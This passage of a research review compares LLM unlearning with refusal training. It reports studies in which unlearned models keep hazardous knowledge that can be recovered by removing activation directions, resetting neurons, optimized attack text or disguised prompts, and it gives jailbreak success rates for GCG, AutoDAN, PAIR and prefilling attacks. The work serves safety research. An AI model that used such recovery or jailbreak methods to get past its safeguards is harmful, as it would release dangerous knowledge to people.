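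Another worry is that a model might be able to reconstruct removed knowledge from what remains. If someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, retraining it on a few facts about the books might let it work out many others from its surrounding knowledge. Retraining would then restore knowledge that had truly gone. Whether the knowledge was hidden or removed may matter little to a developer, because knowledge that is so easy to restore is poorly protected either way. It is also hard to see how a model could reconstruct the exact year of an unrelated event this way.

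### Twenty-three unlearned models from the inside

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to find out how the hiding works in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study they carried out through a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic. They took publicly available models to which other researchers had applied unlearning on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, and compared each neuron before and after unlearning. A neuron here is a small unit within a layer that adds one fixed vector to the model's activations, in an amount that depends on the text. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The figures below come from 凤凰网's report on the study.

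Shone and Dunlap first rescored the models without the answer letters that the usual WMDP test relies on, comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the texts of the four answers. Some models had scored close to 25% on the usual test, as expected from guessing, but 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct text first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Evidently, part of the damage from unlearning was to the step from knowing an answer to choosing its letter.

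This result doesn't depend on fine-tuning or editing the model, so neither could have supplied the answers. But it is limited, because "most" can mean little more than half, and a model may rank the right text above three wrong ones without being able to write it unprompted. Nine of the models did not meet even this standard, although that alone doesn't show that they had lost the knowledge.

Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms. In the first, text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that scrambles the model's later computation. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior activated by a particular trigger. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test used this mechanism. Unlearning shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed only that direction for two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the share of questions on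 which the correct text came first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Arditi and Chughtai had seen much the same thing in RMU two years earlier.

The second mechanism acts late in the model. The right answer seems to form around the middle layers, but a push against it near the output keeps it from ranking first. Shone and Dunlap found this in models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR, which is meant to make safeguards hard to undo by fine-tuning. The push came from neurons that had been active on all kinds of text before unlearning. Unlearning made their activity 3 to 50 times stronger, or several hundred times stronger with TAR.

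In several of the models, Shone and Dunlap reset only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers came first again. This is unlikely to have put the knowledge itself back. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a fact is usually spread over many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they examined, deleting a single fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. A few dozen neurons are therefore too few to store a whole subject, though they may be enough to block it.

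### How close the resemblance to refusal is

Inside a model, refusal can look similar to unlearning. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to a single feature, a pattern in the activations that they associate with refusal, which kept the model from attending to the correct option. When they pushed the activations away from that feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

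Goel and colleagues present this work as preliminary, and it covers only one model. Still, a researcher who measured only accuracy could have mistaken the model's behavior for unlearning. The model scored no better than chance on facts it had just recalled perfectly, and after one change to its activations, it recalled nearly all of them again.

The resemblance to refusal is only partial. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, tested whether unlearned models are simply refusing by looking for a direction in their activations that controls refusal. It covered models made with six unlearning methods, all tested on the WMDP biology questions. Only one model had a clear refusal direction, and removing it cut that model's refusals from 98% to none. The other models evidently hide what they know in some other way. A jailbreak written to stop a model from refusing may therefore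 do nothing to a model whose activations have turned to noise.

### What remaining knowledge means for prompts

An attacker with only a chat window can't remove a direction or reset a neuron, and may be unable to reach knowledge that is still in the weights. For example, a developer could train a model to discuss a subject only after a long random password, which no attacker is likely to guess. A developer can't tell from internal tests whether an unlearned model is like this one or like a model whose knowledge any persistent user can draw out with prompts.

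The two mechanisms suggest different ways a prompt might work. If the disturbance depends on the model recognizing the subject, a prompt that disguises the subject well enough might not trigger it. A late push from neurons that are active on all text has no obvious trigger to avoid, so an attacker would probably need a prompt that favors the right answer strongly enough to outweigh the push. The mechanisms don't show how easy either kind of prompt would be to find.

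*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that unlearning works by drawing the model's focus away from the key words in a question. Prompts that restored this focus recovered some of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, with no access to the model beyond the ability to send it text.

Results vary between methods, however. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried simple prompt attacks on eight unlearning methods across three model families. Against ELM, an attack that needed only ordinary chat access recovered 57.3% accuracy. RMU and TAR resisted these attacks, and Jang and colleagues call both methods' unlearning robust. Yet RMU's lost biology score came back in full once the disturbance was removed, and Shone and Dunlap found that in TAR, among other methods,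 the answer formed before a late push suppressed it. Knowledge can therefore survive unlearning even when simple prompts can't recover it.

Unlike those prompts, the adapted version of GCG that Łucki and colleagues used was designed around the way RMU works, and it did recover most of the lost biology accuracy. They needed the model's weights to compute the attack text, but anyone could then paste it in front of a question.

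## The case for training refusal and unlearning together

If unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge, it looks more like part of the same safeguard as refusal training than a rival to it. A developer could train a model both to refuse and to stop producing the harmful answer. Much existing safety training already does some of each. One example is DPO, which Łucki and colleagues used to represent refusal training.

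### The two halves of DPO

Training changes a model's weights by following the gradient of the loss, so the gradient shows what each example does to the model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it for DPO. Let $r_w$ be the refusal's present probability divided by its original one, and $r_l$ the same ratio for the harmful answer. Training then moves the weights in the direction

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[w\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right], \qquad w = \frac{r_l^{\beta}}{r_w^{\beta}+r_l^{\beta}}.$$

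The first term in the inner brackets makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. Without the refusal, the first term disappears and $r_w^\beta$ becomes 1. This leaves the gradient of NPO, apart from a factor of 2. DPO therefore includes some unlearning, in the sense that it trains directly against the harmful answer.

The loss doesn't determine how much the model learns to refuse and how much it unlearns, because $w$ depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5. If the model only learns to refuse, so that the refusal becomes 10,000 times as likely as before and the harmful answer doesn't change, $w$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.01, and training on that pair almost stops. The same happens if the model only unlearns, so that the harmful answer becomes a ten-thousandth as likely and the refusal doesn't change. With $\beta = 0.1$,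 $w$ would still be 0.28 in either case, and training would keep widening the gap. This helps explain why small-$\beta$ DPO made harmful answers so improbable that Zhang, Yang and colleagues class it as unlearning.

NPO is closer to older unlearning methods than its origin in DPO suggests. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that it becomes gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches 0, and Łucki and colleagues cite this result to argue that NPO isn't a form of safety training.

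*DualOptim+* (2026) treats safety training as a kind of unlearning. It uses 2,000 safety instructions as the forget set and calls ordinary SFT on them "targeted unlearning". That use of the term seems too broad, because SFT barely changes how likely the harmful answer is.

### Methods that fit neither label neatly

Circuit breakers extend RMU's idea from hazardous subjects to harmful behavior in general. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, collected harmful answers $x_s$ and a retain set $x_r$ of mostly ordinary conversations. They then trained a small set of added weights with the loss

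$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CB}} = c_s\max\left(0,\ \cos\left(M_\theta(x_s), M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_s)\right)\right) + c_r\left\|M_\theta(x_r)-M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_r)\right\|_2.$$

The notation is the same as for RMU. The cosine is 1 when the new and original activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it. The second is a retain term like RMU's. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss, with its fixed random direction, but it failed to converge.

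"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" usually removed the request from a harmful training example and kept only the answer, because the request would have triggered the model's existing refusal. The circuit breaker thus learns to act after refusal has failed. For Llama-3-8B, the paper also included refusals in the retain set. Leaving them out made the model harder to attack but reduced its general ability, so the refusal data weren't the source of the added robustness.

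Circuit breakers fit the broad definition of unlearning because they change the weights so that the model no longer produces harmful content, but they probably suppress the content rather than remove it. Zou and colleagues also tested a classifier that only reads the activations and replaces the answer with a refusal when it detects harm. Without changing the model's knowledge, the classifier cut the average ASR on Llama-3-8B from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from detecting harmful content as the model writes the answer. But the attackers did not optimize against the classifier, so these results may overstate how well it works.

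Zhang, Yang and colleagues built Safe Unlearning from an NPO-style loss, SFT on refusals and a retain term. When they left out the refusals, both of their test models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition. When they left out the retain term, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 6.78 to 3.23. The refusals give the model something sensible to write once training has made the harmful answer unlikely. This ablation does not show whether they also make the model harder to attack.

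In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) use one method, LIRA, against both jailbreaks and unwanted knowledge. LIRA changes how a model represents a request internally, before it writes an answer. For jailbreaks, they pair a harmful request that the model refuses with a version that gets past the refusal, then train the model to respond to the second version as it originally responded to the first. They block weight updates that come directly from the answer's tokens, so training mostly changes how the model processes the request. An extended version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the early layers to find new representations of a request that still produce harmful output and training the middle layers to neutralize those representations.

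Unlearning needs a different loss, because it is hard to specify exactly how a model that didn't know the unwanted subject would have answered. Easley and Farquhar train a classifier to detect from the model's activations whether a request concerns that subject, then train the model until the classifier no longer can.

They tested the jailbreak version with PEZ, a gradient-based attack that, like GCG, needs the model's weights. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, AdLIRA lowered the ASR from 57.1% to 1.5%, against 22.2% for circuit breakers. A stronger attack optimized the numbers that represent the input tokens directly, which an ordinary user can't do, and it still succeeded 49.2% of the time. For unlearning, they used the WMDP cybersecurity questions:

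| Model | Fall in accuracy with LIRA (points) | Fall in accuracy with RMU (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2 | 18.7 |

LIRA was therefore about as effective as RMU on this measure, and it avoided the nonsense that RMU often produced. The jailbreak version is best described as refusal training that works on the request, and the other version as unlearning. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the knowledge may still be there in a form the model can't express. They used different data and losses for the two tasks, so their results don't show that one model benefits from both kinds of training.

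Filters that corrupt the input are the easiest case to classify. In ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts), a separate detector checks each prompt for the unwanted subject. If it finds the subject, the system adds noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens before they reach the language model. ECO gets better results on WMDP than the methods Łucki and colleagues tested, but they decline to call it unlearning because the model's weights stay the same. They compare it to a safety filter that returns a fixed refusal, except that ECO adds noise instead of refusing.

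ECO's developers used a different standard: unlearning succeeds if the system's outputs match those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. By that standard, it doesn't matter where the knowledge is. Łucki and colleagues object that an attacker may still retrieve it, and that the developer has to defend the detector, which is itself a small language model. They did not run attacks to test this objection. "Input filter" is a better label for ECO than "unlearning", particularly when the model's weights are public, because a user could run the model without the detector.

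### Refusal training combined with NPO

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (ICML 2025), Zhao, Cai and colleagues set out to train both refusal and unlearning. They argue that DPO teaches refusal poorly for two reasons.

One reason is that the weight $w$ fades once the refusal is far enough ahead of the harmful answer, so DPO stops strengthening the refusal even if the model could still become much more likely to refuse.

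The other reason is that DPO can let probability shift from the refusal to text that is neither the refusal nor the rejected harmful answer, particularly on prompts unlike the training data. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training on a refusal alone raises the refusal's score and lowers the others. DPO also trains against the harmful answer, which lowers that answer's score and raises the others, so the two effects on other text cancel. After a harmful opening, the DPO model was less likely to give the refusal than the original model was.

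Their replacement is DOOR, short for dual-objective optimization for refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,\,y_{l,<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The first part is SFT on modified data. It places an opening of random length from a harmful answer, $y_{l,<k}$, after the request and trains the model to refuse from there. This resembles a prefilling attack and teaches the model to abandon a harmful answer it has already begun. The second part is NPO. As the harmful answer becomes less likely, the push towards refusal no longer weakens, and the general lowering of other text no longer cancels out.

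A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot" after a harmful opening. Zhao and colleagues identified these as tokens that a DPO-trained model made much more likely than the original model did. Changing the weighting formula made little difference to the results.

They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary instructions. The original models wrote the refusals, and copies fine-tuned to comply wrote the harmful answers. The attacks were prefilling, GCG, AutoDAN and Crescendo. In Crescendo, another language model leads the conversation from harmless questions towards a harmful one. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3-8B in percent. They also trained the table's SFT model on harmful openings.

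| Safeguard | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 |

DOOR beat DPO on all four attacks, though the comparison may be unfair to DPO. Zhao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ throughout, and with a smaller value DPO would have kept training the model toward refusals and away from harmful responses for longer.

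DOOR and W-DOOR gave little protection against multi-turn attacks. Of the 94 attack conversations tested on Llama-3-8B, 49 succeeded against the original model, 46 against DOOR, 42 against W-DOOR and 20 against circuit breakers. Circuit breakers also did best against GCG and AutoDAN, but those attacks used requests from HarmBench, and the circuit-breaker model had been trained on HarmBench-style data. It had no such advantage in the multi-turn test, which took its requests from another benchmark.

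General ability held up fairly well. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama-3-8B fell from 57.7% to 57.3% after W-DOOR. Gemma-2-2B fell from 53.6% to 50.7% after W-DOOR, compared with 47.8% after DPO. W-DOOR raised over-refusal by two to three percentage points on both models. Most of the gain in robustness came in the first of ten passes through the training data, and later passes often reduced over-refusal.

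### Which ingredient did the work

A method that combines refusal training and unlearning can do well even if only one of them helped. To test whether both did, a researcher needs to compare four models using the same data and attacks: one with neither method, one with only refusal training, one with only unlearning, and one with both.

The original model, the SFT model and DOOR supply three of these. Against prefilling on Llama-3-8B, refusal training with harmful openings lowered the ASR by 47.6 points, and adding NPO lowered it by another 1.6. Nearly all the protection therefore came from refusal training, whose examples closely resembled the attack. In a separate ablation, each training method worked much better against prefilling when the training included harmful openings, although DPO gained less than SFT.

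NPO mattered more against GCG. Adding it cut the ASR by about a third, from 14.3% to 9.3% on Llama-3-8B and from 15.6% to 10.6% on Gemma-2-2B. It also helped against AutoDAN on Llama-3-8B, but on Gemma-2-2B the multi-turn ASR rose slightly, from 50.5% to 52.5%. W-DOOR, which changes only the refusal half of the loss, lowered that figure to 34.7%, so this improvement came from refusal training.

Zhao and colleagues give no results for NPO alone against GCG and AutoDAN, so the fourth model is missing from those comparisons. They do include it for prefilling, where DPO performed more like NPO than like SFT. This fits their argument that models learn little about refusing from DPO.

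How much unlearning adds also depends on the quality of the refusal training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared Safe Unlearning, which is essentially DOOR without the harmful openings, with SFT that also lacked them. On new requests to Llama-3.1-8B, prefilling succeeded 88% of the time after SFT and never after Safe Unlearning. Unlearning looks decisive there but almost unnecessary in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, mainly because the SFT model in the latter had learned to recover from a harmful opening. Refusal training with harmful openings can also have deeper effects than DPO and NPO. It changed the model's predictions well into the answer, while they mostly changed the first few tokens.

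Zhao and colleagues describe the second part of DOOR as unlearning harmful knowledge, but they measured attack success and the probability of particular answers. They did not test whether the model still knew the facts, so these results do not show that DOOR removes knowledge.

Two safeguards that suppress knowledge can still be better than one if they fail on different prompts. If each let through 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both, but if they failed on the same prompts, 10% still would. Łucki and colleagues found that the same kinds of technique recovered knowledge after DPO, NPO and RMU, which suggests that the failures may overlap, at least for attackers with access to the weights. The DOOR experiments don't show whether the failures overlap for prompt attacks, because Zhao and colleagues computed the GCG and AutoDAN prompts against the original model and reused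 them on every trained model. They also built the multi-turn conversations from the original model's replies. An attacker who searched against DOOR itself might find prompts that get past both its refusal training and its unlearning.

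## Attack success on harmful requests

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang and colleagues ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR against each trained model, whereas Zhao and colleagues reused prompts computed against the original model. The results from Zhang and colleagues are the main evidence that unlearned models give fewer harmful answers than models trained only to refuse.

### A comparison with no jailbreaks in training

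Zhang and colleagues randomly split HarmBench's 200 standard requests into 100 for training and 100 for testing. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal and an open model without safeguards wrote a harmful answer. The researchers checked both by hand. The training data contained no jailbreak prompts, so any resistance to jailbreaks had to come from what the models learned about plain requests.

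The researchers applied six safeguards to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B: SFT on refusals, DPO with a large $\beta$, DPO with a small $\beta$, RMU, circuit breakers and Safe Unlearning. They also trained the undefended models on the 1,000 ordinary conversations used for the others, which may have weakened the undefended models' original safety training.

Each model then received the requests under six conditions: in plain wording, inside ten hand-written jailbreaks, after an AutoDAN search, after a GCG search, after a PAIR search, and with the start of the answer prefilled. The table gives the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B for three of these conditions, measured on the 100 test requests. The last column comes from a separate test on 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests worded to look harmful. All figures are percentages.

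| Safeguard | Hand-written prompts | GCG | PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 67.8 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 |
| SFT | 54.3 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 4.4 |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 24.1 | 34.0 | 48.0 | 8.8 |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0.2 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 35.6 |
| RMU | 0.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 29.6 |

Hand-written prompts worked more than half the time after SFT and less than 1% of the time after Safe Unlearning. Safe Unlearning did almost as well on the test requests as on the requests it was trained on, where hand-written prompts worked 0.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this spread to new subjects a ripple effect. As the paper's title suggests, a model that unlearns the steps of a theft may also become less likely to give the steps for making a bomb.

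PAIR, which needs only chat access, was the most successful attack against most of the unlearned models. It succeeded 15% of the time against Safe Unlearning and 69% against SFT. That gap is about as wide in percentage points as the gap for hand-written prompts, but the ratio is much smaller. PAIR succeeded between four and five times as often against SFT as against Safe Unlearning, while hand-written prompts succeeded almost 70 times as often. On Mistral-7B, PAIR succeeded 65% of the time against SFT, 52% against RMU and 26% against Safe Unlearning, so RMU had only a modest advantage over refusal training. With 100 test requests, a rate of 15% has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the PAIR results for the last four safeguards in the table are too close to rank with confidence.

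The difference between SFT and Safe Unlearning didn't shrink in larger models. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, using models with 3, 14 and 32 billion weights. GCG succeeded 62% to 64% of the time after SFT and 1% to 5% after Safe Unlearning.

However, SFT was a weak baseline. On the test requests to Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered GCG's success rate by only 5 points and didn't lower prefilling's at all. On the training requests, GCG succeeded more often against the SFT model (72%) than against the undefended one (55%). The SFT model was trained to refuse 100 plainly worded requests, whereas a developer worried about jailbreaks would normally include some jailbreak prompts in the training data.

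### The cost in harmless requests

Llama-3.1-8B declined 74 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts after Safe Unlearning and 89 after small-$\beta$ DPO, compared with 10 when undefended and 11 after SFT. Part of the low ASR may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse anything that looks suspicious. But with circuit breakers the model declined only 13 and had a similar ASR, so a low ASR doesn't require this much over-refusal. Over-refusal also varies between models. On Mistral-7B, it was 7.2% for Safe Unlearning and 2.0% for RMU, compared with 2.8% for the undefended model. Zhang and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts like these to the training data would remove much of the problem, as it did for circuit breakers.

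*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), which compares several safeguards on Llama-3-8B, found a similar trade-off for NPO between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Averaged over five tests that needed only chat access, the ASR was 1.1% for NPO, 2.9% for circuit breakers and 7.9% for RMU. But on one set of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, the NPO model complied with only 43% of requests, compared with 72% for the RMU model, 89% for the circuit-breaker model and 92% for the original model.

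The unlearned models also kept much of the ordinary knowledge that harmful answers draw on. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned answers. For example, a harmful answer about downloading pirated files recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, and the matching question was about legal uses of a VPN. After Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B still gave detailed and useful replies to 97% of the questions, and Mistral-7B to 99%. So the training made the models unlikely to give certain facts in a harmful context, but it didn't remove those facts from the models.

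A safe reply is generally poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge. *SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark of hazardous requests from six scientific fields, examined why five models had given safe replies. It counted a model as having the knowledge if the model indicated that it could answer. By that measure, most of the safe replies came from successful safety training and only a small portion from gaps in knowledge. Self-report is a rough measure, but the imbalance was large.

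### The label on DPO

Zhang and colleagues count small-$\beta$ DPO as unlearning because it makes harmful answers very unlikely. Under that classification, every unlearning method in the table resists attacks far better than SFT.

Łucki and colleagues class DPO as refusal training. Under that classification, refusal training no longer trails unlearning against hand-written prompts. The best refusal-trained model in the table has an ASR of 0.2%, and the best unlearned model has 0.5%.

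The first definition also makes the conclusion partly circular, because if unlearning means making harmful answers improbable, unlearned models would be expected to write fewer of them. A narrower result about training data and losses holds under either label. When the training data contains no jailbreaks, training a model to make harmful answers less likely protects it much better than training it to imitate refusals.

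Even that push may not produce high perplexity. Large-$\beta$ DPO cut the ASR for hand-written prompts from 67.8% to 24.1%, while perplexity on the harmful answers rose only from 1.7 to 2.2. Perplexity averages over a whole answer, so it can stay low despite a large change in the first few words, where DPO has much of its effect. The ASR also did not follow perplexity closely among the stronger methods. Harmful answers had far lower perplexity after RMU than after Safe Unlearning, yet PAIR succeeded less often against RMU.

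Another reason Safe Unlearning is hard to label is that it also trains on refusals, and the ablation without them doesn't show how much of the protection they provide. Training on refusals isn't essential for a low ASR, since RMU and circuit breakers reached one on Llama-3.1-8B without a refusal loss in this study. But it does affect what the user sees. Safe Unlearning usually declined in fluent sentences, while circuit breakers more often produced nonsense.

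### Harms that the training missed

When PAIR succeeded against an unlearned model, the request was often open-ended, such as a request for a post that presents a group of people as an economic burden. This fits the earlier argument that unlearning works best where harmful answers resemble one another.

Zhang and colleagues then used AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark organized around the risks named in regulations and company policies, to look for other weak spots. They took 15 requests from each of its 16 categories and ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B after Safe Unlearning on HarmBench. The model failed mainly on requests involving the implicit and purpose-dependent harms described earlier. A request to sort people's profiles by nationality, for example, contains no dangerous fact but can produce a biased result. In privacy, sexual content and extremism, what counted as harmful could also depend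 on the developer's policy.

A model's average attack success rate (ASR) depends on the mix of harms in the benchmark. A model could resist most attacks that seek weapons instructions but often give in to those that seek propaganda, so its average would change if a tester altered the proportions.

### Whether forgetting extends to disguised requests

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) directly challenged the ripple effect in *Exclusive Unlearning*, concluding that unlearning a list of harmful examples does not generalize well enough to jailbreaks. They wanted to build assistants for a single field, either medicine or mathematics, from four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

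They compared DPO on 40,000 preference pairs with gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful questions and answers. Both methods also trained on 40,000 examples from the chosen field. To make the jailbreak test, Sasaki and colleagues put 100 harmful questions into each of 20 jailbreak prompts that the Safe Unlearning researchers had published. The ASR on these 2,000 prompts, in percent, was:

| Model | DPO, medicine | Unlearning, medicine | DPO, mathematics | Unlearning, mathematics |
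|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.7 | 21.0 | 16.3 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.5 | 25.5 | 8.7 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20.8 | 22.5 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28.6 | 42.1 | 28.5 | 42.0 |

DPO did better than unlearning in six of the eight comparisons, but the results are less uniform than the paper's summary implies. Sasaki and colleagues put the usual attack success rate after DPO at around 5% to 10%. That range roughly fits the Llama models, but both OLMo models stayed between 19% and 29%. In mathematics, unlearning easily beat DPO on the two smallest models.

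The two studies agree that forgetting spreads to harmful questions outside the training data. Gradient ascent brought the ASR on the same 100 questions, asked without a jailbreak, to zero for all four models in both fields. The starting rate was high in one case, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered 61% of these questions after training on mathematics alone and none after unlearning was added. The studies disagree about whether the forgetting also holds when a jailbreak disguises the question.

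The attacks are unlikely to explain the disagreement, since most of the jailbreak prompts are the same types that Zhang and colleagues used. The training differed much more. Sasaki and colleagues used plain gradient ascent without training the model on refusals. Zhang and colleagues trained on refusals and used a loss whose gradient shrinks as an answer becomes unlikely. Both studies used refusals or other safe answers when training with DPO, which may be why it did reasonably well in both.

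The retain data probably matter too. Zhang and colleagues used general conversations, while Sasaki and colleagues used material from one field, and training on that material weakened the models' existing safeguards. Medical training alone raised the jailbreak ASR of Llama-3.2-3B from 18.1% to 60.3%. With unlearning, it was 25.5%, so unlearning undid most of the damage but not all of it. For Llama-3.2-1B, Sasaki and colleagues kept the harmful examples and the balance between the two losses the same in both fields, but the ASR after unlearning was 21.0% with medical retain data and 0.6% with mathematical retain data. A result that changes this much with the retain data can't support a general verdict on unlearning.

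Sasaki and colleagues also propose a mechanism, based on a map of the activations that an unlearned model computes at the end of each prompt. Plain harmful questions clustered in a region where the model no longer gave sensible answers. Jailbreak prompts moved some of the same questions towards the region of ordinary requests, where the model still worked normally. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar shift, but expected unlearning to hold because the harmful answers remain similar to one another. Both accounts could be right if a model can learn to break down either when it recognizes a harmful question, which a disguise can prevent, or when it starts to write a harmful answer, which a disguise affects less. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

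*DUET* (2026) provides further evidence that changing a request's framing is enough to get past some unlearned models. It tested its own unlearning method on requests presented as academic research or as material for fan fiction. The method had the lowest attack success rate of those compared but remained vulnerable.

### Forgetting everything outside one field

Sasaki and colleagues respond to the problem of disguises by no longer listing what a model should forget. Exclusive Unlearning specifies only what to keep. The model generates text freely, and training makes that text less likely while ordinary fine-tuning preserves the chosen field:

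$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EU}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right] - (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. For texts of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the first average can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,u\right) - T\log V,$$

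where $u$ gives every token the same probability and KL measures how far the model's predictions are from $u$. The second term is constant, so training pushes the model towards choosing tokens at random on everything except the retained field. A separate check detects this near-random output and replaces it with a fixed refusal. Sasaki and colleagues gave the same check to the gradient-ascent models, so their ASR figures describe a model together with a monitor.

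The method reduced the ASR on the 2,000 jailbreak prompts to 0.3% or less for all four models in both fields, but it caused a severe loss of other abilities. OLMo-2-7B's average accuracy on four medical tests fell only from 50.6% to 47.5%, but its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 71.3% to 0.4%. A hospital might accept that loss in a medical assistant, but it would be unacceptable in a general chatbot.

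Even this drastic training seems to have suppressed harmful abilities without erasing them. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of the resulting models on 400 general instructions, its ASR rose to about 40%. They recommend the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards.

### Refusal training that has seen jailbreaks

The SFT model in Zhang and colleagues' study was not trained on jailbreaks. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, show a simple way to include them. They record a model's reply to a plain harmful request, normally a refusal, and then use SFT to train the model to reply the same way to a jailbroken version. This reduced successful jailbreaks of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried training the model's activations to match on the two versions, but training on the written replies worked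 better.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies the same idea to almost the same data split that Zhang and colleagues used, with 100 HarmBench requests for training and 100 others for testing, but it pairs each training request with a jailbroken version taken from PAIR. Adding this kind of SFT to the original comparison would make it a much fairer test of refusal training.

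In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test. They compared several unlearning methods with the kind of refusal training that Lu and colleagues had compared with Eraser, in which a developer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it to decline the prompts that worked. One of the unlearning methods, CKU, comes from *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (2025). It identifies neurons that support the model's existing safeguards and applies unlearning only to the others. JPU is Wang and colleagues' own new method.

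The table's mixed set combines prompts from six jailbreak methods with 50 harmful requests, about 70,000 prompts in total. The figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B.

| Safeguard | GCG | AutoDAN | Mixed set | Over-refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 9.0 | 18.7 | 16.4 | 3.2 |
| Refusal training on jailbreaks | 1.9 | 6.5 | 15.1 | 6.0 |
| Eraser | 3.5 | 7.9 | 15.9 | 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 3.3 | 7.1 | 15.7 | 5.4 |
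| Circuit breakers | 3.7 | 7.5 | 14.8 | 5.6 |
| CKU | 2.7 | 6.0 | 14.1 | 5.1 |
| JPU | 1.0 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 1.6 |

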